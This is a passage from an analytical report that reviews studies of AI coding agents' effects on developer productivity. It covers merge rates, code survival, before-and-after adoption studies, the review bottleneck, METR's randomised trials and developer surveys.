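| People | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

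People do better on both easy and hard tasks, but the agent has the higher merge rate because it gets mostly easy ones. Selection could also lower agents' merge rates if developers gave them tedious or doubtful jobs that nobody much minded abandoning. Merge rates are therefore a poor measure of relative ability unless the tasks are similar.

### How long the code lasts

Owners who merge bad code may have to rewrite it soon afterwards, so Popescu and colleagues also followed the code over time. They took 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each agent and the same number for people, and checked them after three days, one week and three weeks. Their main measure was

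survival rate = added lines still unchanged ÷ all added lines

Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact after three days. The share was lower for every agent at all three points in time. Developers also rewrote and deleted a larger proportion of agents' code than of human code, mostly within the first few days.

The differences in survival were small. The researchers report them as Cliff's delta, which here is the share of randomly chosen agent-human pairs in which the agent code did better minus the share in which the human code did. The values ranged from −0.05 to −0.14, so even against the worst agent, human code did better only 14 percentage points more often than agent code. The gap in rewriting was somewhat larger, at up to 0.29.

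Some of the gap may come from the size of the changes. A commit counts as intact only if nobody touches any of its lines, which is less likely for a longer one. The median pull request was about 60 lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. If each line had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being edited, 94% of 60-line changes would stay intact but only 69% of 376-line ones, even if the code were equally good. Real edits come in clusters, so the effect would be weaker, but it would still favour people.

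The measurement also started with the agent's initial version, before review, so some of the rewriting may be ordinary corrections made before the merge, which a human developer might have made privately before saving anything. Three weeks is too short to show whether a design will cause trouble a year later. The results are good evidence that people don't throw away most merged agent code at once, but weak evidence that it is worse than human code.

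### Projects with and without earlier AI tools

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) looked at whole projects instead of individual changes. It compared projects before and after their first agent pull request, using data up to November 2025. The agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 projects. Another 117 already showed signs of AI-assisted code editors such as Cursor.

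To allow for growth that would have happened anyway, the researchers matched these projects with similar ones that had not adopted agents. If adopters went from 100 to 150 commits a month while the matched projects went from 100 to 110, the estimated effect would be 1.5 ÷ 1.1, a gain of 36%. The average monthly effects were as follows:

| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used AI tools |
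|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% | +19%, not statistically significant |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

"Complexity" here is a score for how hard code is to follow, which rises with, for example, conditions nested inside other conditions.

The contrast in commits is unlikely to be due to chance. The published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 23% to 51% for projects new to AI and −14% to 23% for projects that had used earlier AI tools. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the second group had already made the easy gains. But those projects were also much more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68, and probably reviewed changes more strictly, so earlier AI use may have had little to do with the contrast.

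The study may overstate the gains in projects new to AI. It included adopters only if they had at least ten agent pull requests, which left out projects that gave up on an agent after a few pull requests. The matched projects did not have to meet a similar requirement. Commits also more than doubled in the month of adoption, partly because that month by definition includes an agent's work.

The findings on quality are a more serious problem for enthusiasts, since the code became more complex even where output hardly rose. Developers who maintain it may later lose some of the time the agent saved. In projects that had used earlier AI tools, however, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so an agent can't have caused that. The researchers call such early differences concerning. Complexity is also only a warning sign of poor quality, because a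 program that does more will often be harder to follow.

For the 117 projects with earlier tools, the data are compatible with anything from a 5% fall in warnings to a 49% rise. The increase in the other group is more certain. Many warnings concern style or code that works but might confuse a reader, so an 18% rise in warnings doesn't mean an 18% rise in bugs.

### Company claims and private code

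Public code makes some of the companies' claims easier to believe. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, and there are public projects where agents helped with more than 80% of the commits. Anyone can download one of these projects, run it and read its history. The researchers' lists of markers are also public, so a sceptic can repeat the counts.

Public code is a small sample of all code, however. Amplifying's weekly figures for all agents add up to about 3 million pull requests a month, while GitHub's figures imply about 18 million in March 2026. Lost markers explain some of the difference, but most of the missing pull requests are probably in private repositories, where companies do their commercial work.

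Agents may do better or worse in private repositories. Robbes and colleagues point out that open-source contributors often pay for agents themselves, while some companies can justify spending over $1,000 a month on each developer. Companies also have more reviewers and stricter release procedures than hobbyists. Most of the public evidence on merges and code survival dates from mid-2025, so it covers weaker agents than those behind GitHub's September 2026 figures.

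A repository also can't show whether anyone needed the software. An agent could build an expense tracker with tidy commits, passing tests and every pull request merged, and the app's owner might never open it again. Researchers have to look at releases and app use to find out whether people use what agents help to build.

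## Studies comparing output before and after adoption

Four studies published since November 2025 compare what developers or companies produced before and after they adopted agents. All four found clear gains in code or pull requests. Two also counted finished software, where the gain was much smaller or too small to detect.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A developer who produces more after adopting an agent might have done so anyway, because people often try a new tool when they start a busy project. Two study designs account for this in different ways.

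In a matched event study, researchers pair each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt, and track both before and after the adoption date. Suppose Ana starts using Claude Code in September 2025, when she makes 10 commits a week. Her match is Ben, who also made 10 commits a week in September 2024. Thirty weeks after those starting dates, Ana's rate has risen by 120%, to 22 commits a week, and Ben's by 10%, to 11, so the estimated effect is 110 percentage points. Researchers must assume that Ana's output would also have risen by 10% without Claude Code. They can't test this directly, but they can check that adopters and their matches had similar output trends before adoption.

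A staggered difference-in-differences study relies on firms adopting at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in October, the second firm's output until October shows what the first might have done without agents. This assumes that both firms would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted. That assumption fails if the first firm bought agents in March because it was about to start a large project.

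### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They used confidential Microsoft records to find Copilot users, and traces in public projects to find Claude Code and Codex users. They matched these users with developers from a year earlier, because developers in 2025 who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. Each match had to have opened a pull request on the equivalent day, so that both people were actively working.

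The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were as follows:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not reported | +30% |

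The last column, which contains the paper's headline results, adds up effects measured on different people. The autocomplete users adopted in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the researchers did not follow any one group from no AI to all three tools. A third of the 30% gain in releases comes from autocomplete, so 20% is the better figure for judging agents.

These averages also count every developer equally, however little they do. The least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, increased their commits by 217% after adopting sync agents. The most active quarter, who had averaged about 21, increased theirs by 62%. Weighting each group by its earlier output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, instead of 109%.

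The release figures cover far fewer people because the researchers had to leave out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. This excludes people who used an agent to finish their first product, which may make the estimate too low. The gain also varies by agent. Claude Code users released 29% more, but users of Codex or Copilot's sync agent showed almost no gain. The researchers warn that differences between agents may reflect who uses them.

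To check whether people had simply adopted agents during busy periods, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had a burst of activity but no lasting gain. Developers who started using Docker, a program for packaging software, had a lasting 23% gain in commits. Even if that gain were entirely due to busy periods, most of the 109% gain from sync agents would remain.

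The timing of the gains is better evidence that the agents' ability matters. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits levelled off in mid-2025 and rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early adopters of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, had no similar rise. Enthusiasm for a new tool can't easily explain a jump months after people adopted it.

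### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, because a release doesn't show that anyone wanted the software. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, although that growth began before agents were common. On Google Play, a long decline stopped in early 2025 and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no comparable rise.

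The researchers then added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google Play and Chrome's store. The total did not rise in any of these stores, so the average new app attracted fewer users. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

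The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may get few downloads because search results and recommendation lists have limited space. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which presumably accounts for much of the paid work that agents do.

### The weak-link model

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the scarcest input limits the whole. In their six-layer production line, if AI multiplies one layer's output by A and people do the same amount of work at the next layer as before, that next layer's output rises by a factor of

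G = [w × A^(−k) + (1 − w)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The weight w measures how heavily the layer depends on the one below, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the lower layer's output and people's work.

An illustrative case with a single layer shows how strong the limit can be. Give code and human work equal weights, so that w is 0.5, and set the elasticity at 0.25, which makes k equal to 3. Eight times as much code then gives

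G = [0.5 × 8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Eight times as much code raises output by 25.9%. Doubling the code would raise it by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26.0%. With an elasticity of 1, as in the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, eight times as much code would instead multiply output by 2.83.

Demirer and colleagues obtained the elasticity of 0.25 by fitting the model to the autocomplete results, with a weight of 0.75 on the layer below. Autocomplete is the simplest case because it helps only with writing lines. In the fitted model, a 228% increase in lines of code leads to about 9% more releases after the remaining five layers, close to the 10% they measured. Even unlimited code would raise releases by just over 9% in the model.

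Sync agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling, so they probably do more than supply code. The researchers attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. If so, better agents could raise the limit by taking over more of those stages. Alternatively, developers who spend less time typing may spend more time on review, which the model excludes by holding their effort at each layer fixed.

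The elasticity is a rough estimate, made by fitting two parameters to five data points and assuming that both parameters are the same at every layer. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised and the result suggestive.

### Why Kwa's elasticity is higher

Kwa's calculation of productivity at Anthropic seems to rule out an elasticity as low as 0.25. Under his equations, that value would mean AI had made an hour of coding about 270 times as productive, which is hard to believe.

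However, Kwa and Demirer and colleagues use different inputs. Kwa compares all of a researcher's code with all of their other work, whereas the weak-link model compares the output of one stage with the human effort at the next. The workers also differ. Kwa's are Anthropic staff who use the agents of 2026 and can move their time to wherever it is most useful, while the 0.25 comes from GitHub developers who used autocomplete in 2022. The elasticity could therefore be near 1 for the Anthropic staff and near 0.25 for the GitHub developers.

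The GitHub results cast doubt on Kwa's assumption that people wouldn't write eight times as much code unless it was worth their time. Developers who adopted sync agents changed about 8.4 times as many lines as before, an increase similar to that of Anthropic's engineers, but released only 20% more software. Evidently, writing much more code doesn't guarantee much more output. But research code often doesn't need to be released. A script that runs one experiment correctly is useful even if the researcher then deletes it.

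### Finished work at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies rather than GitHub developers, many of whom work alone or code as a hobby. It used a staggered difference-in-differences design and data on about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

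Chen and Stratton argue that later adopters are a fair comparison because the time a company takes to approve an AI tool has little to do with how fast it is growing. Companies that approve tools quickly may be better run in other ways. This would not distort the estimate if their advantage were constant, but it would if the advantage began to grow at about the time of adoption.

AI assistants, which suggest code as people work, had small effects. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These averages include staff who never used the agents, which partly explains why they are lower than the GitHub figures. If half of a company's engineers used agents and each opened 46% more pull requests, the company would open 23% more.

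Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting closed entries in Jira, which many companies use to track tasks. An ordinary entry closes once the work is in use, and a larger one, called an epic, closes when a whole feature or project is complete. Both counts rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%.

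Finished work may still have increased. The results are compatible with a gain of 8%, which for a company with 1,000 engineers would be worth about as much as hiring 80 more. But at most about half of the 23% gain in pull requests carried through to finished work.

The count could also miss a gain if teams put more work into each task. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found that the average prediction had not changed. Their method might miss extra work that teams never wrote down, such as more thorough tests.

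Companies could instead have used the gain to produce the same software with fewer people. The study rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers it rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The results are therefore consistent with companies doing the same amount of work with 10% fewer engineers.

Jellyfish has some interest in the conclusion, since companies buy its software partly to find out where work gets stuck. But it reviewed the manuscript only for confidential information. Fellowships and research programmes at Stripe, Harvard and Schmidt Sciences funded the study.

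### Microsoft's engineers

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied their colleagues at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Engineers could use Claude Code or Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that takes typed commands in a terminal. Microsoft's internal records show who used each tool and when, so the researchers didn't have to infer usage from public traces.

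The researchers took engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and forecast how many pull requests they would have merged without it. The forecast, called a synthetic control, used ten groups of engineers who never adopted either tool. A statistical model estimated how the groups' output had tracked the adopters' over the previous 15 months, then projected that relationship forward. Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than forecast, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false adoption date in October 2025, the change was −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero.

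The 24% is the extra gain from command-line agents. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their code editors, so the figure leaves out any gain from those tools. On the other hand, people who adopted in the first week were probably keener than most. The forecast also can't account for anything that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch on their teams.

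The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it was shrinking. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of open-source projects, in which the gain from Cursor had disappeared by the third month.

They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on at least five. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, but in weeks when people code more, they have both more reason to use an agent and more pull requests to merge. The researchers therefore treat this result as an association.

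Among engineers who used only one of the tools, the gain was 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker. They suggest that the gap may arise because people use the tools for different tasks, or because Copilot CLI suits Microsoft's way of working. Shortly after the study ended, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. That policy would have reduced the number of Claude Code users at Microsoft regardless of the agent's capability.

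In the adoption data, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. Colleagues' use was less strongly associated with whether the engineer kept using it. The association could arise because engineers learn from each other, follow fashion, or work with people similar to themselves. It is a reason not to count a thousand adopters in one company as a thousand independent judgments.

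### Cursor's customers

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who studied companies that use Cursor, found the largest gain in merged pull requests. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes the study's difference-in-differences comparison around the time Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Weekly merges rose 39% more at 24 organisations with Cursor than at 8 without it.

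The 39% figure is based on 32 organisations. The 1,000 organisations and tens of thousands of developers that reports of the study often mention are from its data on how people use the agent. Only eight organisations were in the comparison group, so one unusual company could change the result noticeably. If merges at one of the eight fell by 40% because a project ended, the group's average would fall by 5%, and the agent would look that much better.

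Sarkar also checked whether the extra code caused problems. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that companies did not undo significantly more changes in the short run, and that the share of bug fixes fell. This is evidence that the agent did not simply fill projects with faulty code, though some faults take longer than six months to appear.

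Cursor benefits from the result, and it partnered with Sarkar on a later paper about how developers respond to better models. LeadDev quotes Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, as saying that there is not yet a single definitive measure of AI's economic effect on software engineering.

| Study | Where the data came from | Gain in pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | GitHub and Microsoft | +65% opened, with sync agents | +20% releases |
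| Chen and Stratton | Jellyfish | +23% | no significant gain, at most 12% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft | +24% merged | not measured |
| Sarkar | Cursor | +39% merged | not measured |

Interested companies supplied data for all four studies, but not all of the results favor them. Microsoft's records helped show that Copilot's sync agent had hardly any effect on releases. The studies also used different comparison groups and mostly different people, so one error is unlikely to have produced all of the gains. A rise of around a quarter in pull requests at large companies seems well supported. There is less evidence on finished work, and neither of the two studies that measured it found as large a gain.

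### The review queue

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Limited review time can cancel out a gain in submissions. In a hypothetical team, developers submit 45 changes a week and reviewers have time for 50. With agents, submissions rise by 23% to about 55. The team can merge only 50, a gain of 11%, and the queue grows by about five changes a week. If each review also takes 10% longer, the reviewers can handle only about 45, and the team merges no more than it did before adopting agents.

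Like Anthropic, Google Cloud is an agent maker with a review bottleneck. It says the limit has moved from writing code to having people review, test and integrate it.

The developers of Microsoft's .NET runtime have given one of the more detailed accounts. The runtime is a demanding test because its code runs to millions of lines and Microsoft counts more than seven million developers who use .NET each month. According to a summary on daily.dev, the team tried Copilot's async agent for ten months and merged 535 of its 878 pull requests. The agent succeeded most often at removing and tidying old code (85%) and least often at making programs faster (55%). The team concluded that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

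About two thirds of the lines the agent added to .NET were tests. Tests normally save reviewers work, but the agent may have mistaken a bug for correct behaviour when writing some of them. For example, if an agent misunderstood how an online shop's discount codes should work, it could write a test that requires the wrong price. The test would pass, and a reviewer who relied on it would approve the mistake.

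### Unreliable agents or unprepared companies

The review bottleneck could exist because agents' code is often wrong and people have to check it, or because companies still work as they did when writing code was slow. Demirer says in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* that people have to step in for some tasks because AI does them badly, but that the findings also reflect ways of working that companies designed before AI.

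The rise in revisions supports the first explanation. If agents produced more code of the same quality, the review queue would get longer, but reviewers would send back the same share of changes. The .NET team also found that the agent struggled with judgments about how the program should fit together, which tests can't easily check. In public projects, people rewrote agents' code somewhat sooner than human code.

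But some of the extra revisions could have other causes. Jellyfish found that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code on average, so reviewers have more to object to. Reviewers may also examine code more closely when they know an agent wrote it. Developers may have stopped reading their own changes before submitting them, a habit that a company could correct without a better agent.

The second explanation is that code review, which long predates agents, may not keep up with their output. A company that planned its reviews around how fast people type will have a backlog when code arrives faster, even if every line is correct. Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving some people from writing code to later stages. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, says that for many teams, writing code was never the main constraint. It also says that cautious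 companies give agents low-risk maintenance instead of the features customers are waiting for.

Some evidence suggests that adapting helps. The .NET team's success rate rose from 42% to about 71% after it gave the agent proper setup instructions, although newer models may have contributed. In the later Cursor study, developers began giving better models harder tasks four to six weeks after the models arrived. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi attributes the delay partly to companies having to reorganise their work. Requests for help with code review rose by 51% over the study's eight months, so some developers were already using agents for review, which was the bottleneck.

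This explanation's weakness is that it can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, since a company can always adapt further. It also depends partly on the first explanation. The most obvious way to clear a review queue is to review less, which is safe only if the agent makes few serious mistakes. Better organisation can fix badly timed reviews and unclear instructions, but it can't remove the need to check code that is often wrong. The increase in revisions suggests that unreliable code was part of the problem up to March 2026, when Chen and Stratton's data end, though how large a part is still unknown.

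Staggered adoption offers a way to test whether time to adapt makes a difference. On any given date, a company that adopted agents 18 months ago can use the same models as one that adopted last month, but it has had much longer to adapt. Adaptation matters if the experienced companies finish more work per pull request, but if both groups have the same backlog, the agents are probably the problem. The comparison would have to account for early adopters being unusual companies.

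The opposite comparison would keep the company the same and change the agent. Commits jumped after Claude Opus 4.5 launched, but Demirer and colleagues don't report whether reviewers then spent less time on each change or sent fewer back. Jellyfish's records include reviews and extend past the launch, so they could probably be used to check this. If revisions fell within weeks of a launch at companies that kept the same review rules, that would suggest unreliable code had been slowing those companies down.

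Companies could also test the code directly by having reviewers assess changes of similar size and difficulty without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them. The reviewers could record how long each review took and how many faults they found. For low-risk work, a company could choose half of the agent's changes at random and release them after automated tests alone. If those changes caused no more failures than the reviewed ones, the company could shorten its queue by dropping review for this kind of work.

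## Randomised trials and developer surveys

The before-and-after studies had to estimate what adopters would have produced without agents. A randomised trial largely avoids this problem because AI use is assigned at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. But few such trials of coding agents exist, partly because many developers now refuse to do half of their work without AI. Surveys are much easier to run, but they rely on people knowing how much AI helps them, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge this.

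### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects were mature, had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

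On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%. But the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

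The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Suppose a task took 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI. A developer who believed in the 20% saving would think the task would have taken 149 minutes by hand, so AI had saved half an hour. Outside experts were even further off. Economists forecast a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

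These developers' forecasts of how long each task would take matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6. They could tell long tasks from short ones but not how AI changed the time a task took, presumably because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output or sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

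The slowdown found in the trial is now out of date. Robbes and colleagues point out that the agent had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively, not autonomously. The developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and slowed down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues said that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might gain a lot. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

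The perception gap may last longer, because it depends on people's judgment as well as model quality. Inexperience could explain part of it, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again assigned at random. The results in METR (2026) look quite different from the first trial's:

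| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the follow-up's figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

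Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5%.

METR had other problems too. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

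The early-2025 trial probably had some of the same bias. The participant quoted above also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown may therefore make AI look less useful than it was across all of these developers' work. The perception gap is harder to explain this way, because the developers were estimating AI's effect on the tasks in the trial.

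The trials may also overstate AI's benefit. METR notes that developers in both trials may have listed some tasks partly because AI had made them quick to do.

### What refusing to work without AI shows

Kwa treats developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign that it makes them much more productive. METR's hourly pay gives this interpretation some support. At $50 an hour, the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks would have earned $1,000 for doing one by hand and $100 for doing it with AI, but still preferred to keep such tasks out of the trial.

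However, that choice depended on what the developer believed about AI, and the developers in the early-2025 trial had been wrong about how it affected their speed. Many of them kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average. Another developer in the follow-up compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But people take taxis partly for comfort, so a developer's preference for AI doesn't show that it makes them faster.

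People may also reject a tool that helps them. In a trial from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, 20 experienced Copilot users who had never used agents tried both Copilot and OpenHands, All Hands AI's coding agent, in random order. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, they completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Yet 60% of the participants said they would prefer Copilot for everyday work. Many felt they understood the agent's changes less well, a sensible reason to prefer Copilot if they have to maintain the code.

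Developers may also refuse because they are out of practice. PPC Land reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without. If a year of ordinary work with AI has a similar effect, developers will find it harder to go back to working by hand, whether or not AI has made them faster than they used to be.

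A developer can easily mistake a 19% slowdown for a 20% saving, but is much less likely to mistake two hours of work for 20. So the refusals are decent evidence that agents save a lot of time on some tasks. They are weak evidence about the average task, and some of the reluctance was surely about comfort or pay.

METR also tried to put a price on the preference. In its survey of technical workers, described below, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it used Claude to estimate the salaries, some respondents offered more than their whole pay, and employers get much of the benefit of faster work. METR suggests a stricter version of the survey in which some respondents would actually lose access for a month.

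### Trials at companies and universities

The best-known of the larger trials predates agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which covered 4,867 developers and gave a random subset of them an assistant that suggested code completions. It reports that developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, so the estimate is rough even with thousands of developers. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's finding that AI helped least where people knew the code best.

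The Carnegie Mellon trial did test an agent, and it measured developers' working time separately from total time. On tasks they completed correctly, people actively worked for an average of 12.5 minutes with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The total time was about 28 minutes with either, because people had to wait for the agent, so the agent saves developers time only if they do something useful while waiting. The two averages also cover different sets of tasks, since people completed some tasks only with the agent. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), the paper on the trial, cautions against immediately adopting existing agents because of their limitations for users.

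A much larger trial took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT services firm. Its registration, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), describes the design but contains no results. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to three groups and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group had no AI, one had Copilot with a small Claude model, and one had Copilot with a choice of stronger models. Everyone had seven hours for 14 programming tasks, and hidden tests scored their code.

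The design avoids many of the problems that spoiled METR's follow-up. The researchers chose the tasks, so participants could not reserve the best ones for AI. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned which group they were in only when they logged in. They could still give up after learning their group, but a task without a submission scored zero instead of being dropped from the results.

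The same models also attempt every task with no human involvement, which should show how much people add. Each participant gets half of the tasks as precise specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical person. The researchers expect AI to help less with the interview tasks, where people have to work out what the software should do.

The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt, so the results may understate how much AI helps with easy work. They also assume that employees in non-coding jobs would score zero without AI, so any gain reported for that group depends partly on this assumption. The test lasted one day, so it did not measure whether the code would be easy to maintain.

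These trials measure different things (time, completed tasks, correct answers and test scores), so averaging them into one figure would make little sense. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviews the wider research on AI coding assistants and finds 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using only five. It concludes that assistants can support productivity, but the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for every setting.

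### Surveys of use and trust

Most evidence on developer productivity comes from developers' own reports, according to Murphy-Hill and colleagues. People are probably better at reporting whether they use an agent than how much time it saves them, so surveys of use deserve more trust than surveys of time saved.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 people who answered in October 2025. All of them had used AI at work in the past year, so the survey leaves out people who don't use it. Sonar asked what percentage of the code they had committed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools", and the 979 answers averaged 42%. Only 25% of respondents used agents regularly, so much of that code probably came from autocomplete and chatbots.

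JetBrains, which sells code editors and its own coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. An earlier JetBrains survey (2026) also found 90% for January, but that was the share who regularly used any AI tool at work, including chatbots. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed.

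The company also asked about code written in the previous month. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives averages of 47% for code fully generated by agents, 38% for code written with some AI assistance and 27% for code written by hand. These add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the middle of each range. For example, a developer whose true shares were 85%, 10% and 5% would choose "81%–99%" once and "1%–20%" twice. JetBrains would count these as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111%. Scaling the averages down to total 100% gives roughly 42%, 34% and 24%.

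Sonar's 42% and JetBrains' 47% measure different things. Sonar's figure includes code that people wrote with significant help from AI. The nearest JetBrains equivalent, after scaling, is about 76%. Part of the gap between 42% and 76% is probably real growth between the surveys, and part comes from different respondents and from JetBrains counting even slight assistance.

Developers also vary widely around these averages. About 22% in the JetBrains survey had agents write more than 80% of their code, so the engineers who say they no longer write any are a minority. The share above 80% was 32–35% in East Asia and around 16% in Europe. The agents' ability alone can't explain this regional difference, just as it can't explain the difference between Codex users inside and outside OpenAI.

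Sonar's respondents used AI heavily without trusting it much. Only 4% completely agreed that AI code is functionally correct, which Sonar reports as 96% not fully trusting it. That 96% includes people who somewhat agreed, and few careful developers would completely trust a colleague's code either. More tellingly, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Among respondents, 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 27% said it took less.

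Even so, only 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it. Some of the others may rely on tests or a colleague's review before merging. But if everyone assumes someone else will check, a fault like the one in the online shop's discount codes can easily reach customers.

Sonar has an interest in these answers because it sells SonarQube, which checks code for faults. Its summary, Sonar (2026), also says that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code. JetBrains has the opposite interest because it benefits if agents look indispensable.

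Some of Sonar's results have no obvious commercial slant. Of those who used AI, 62% rated it very or extremely effective for starting new projects with mostly AI-generated code, but only 42% did so for adding to or changing existing code. This fits the slowdown METR found on large, old projects. Sonar also found that 35% of developers used AI tools through personal accounts rather than employer-approved ones, which management mandates can't easily explain.

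### Task substitution

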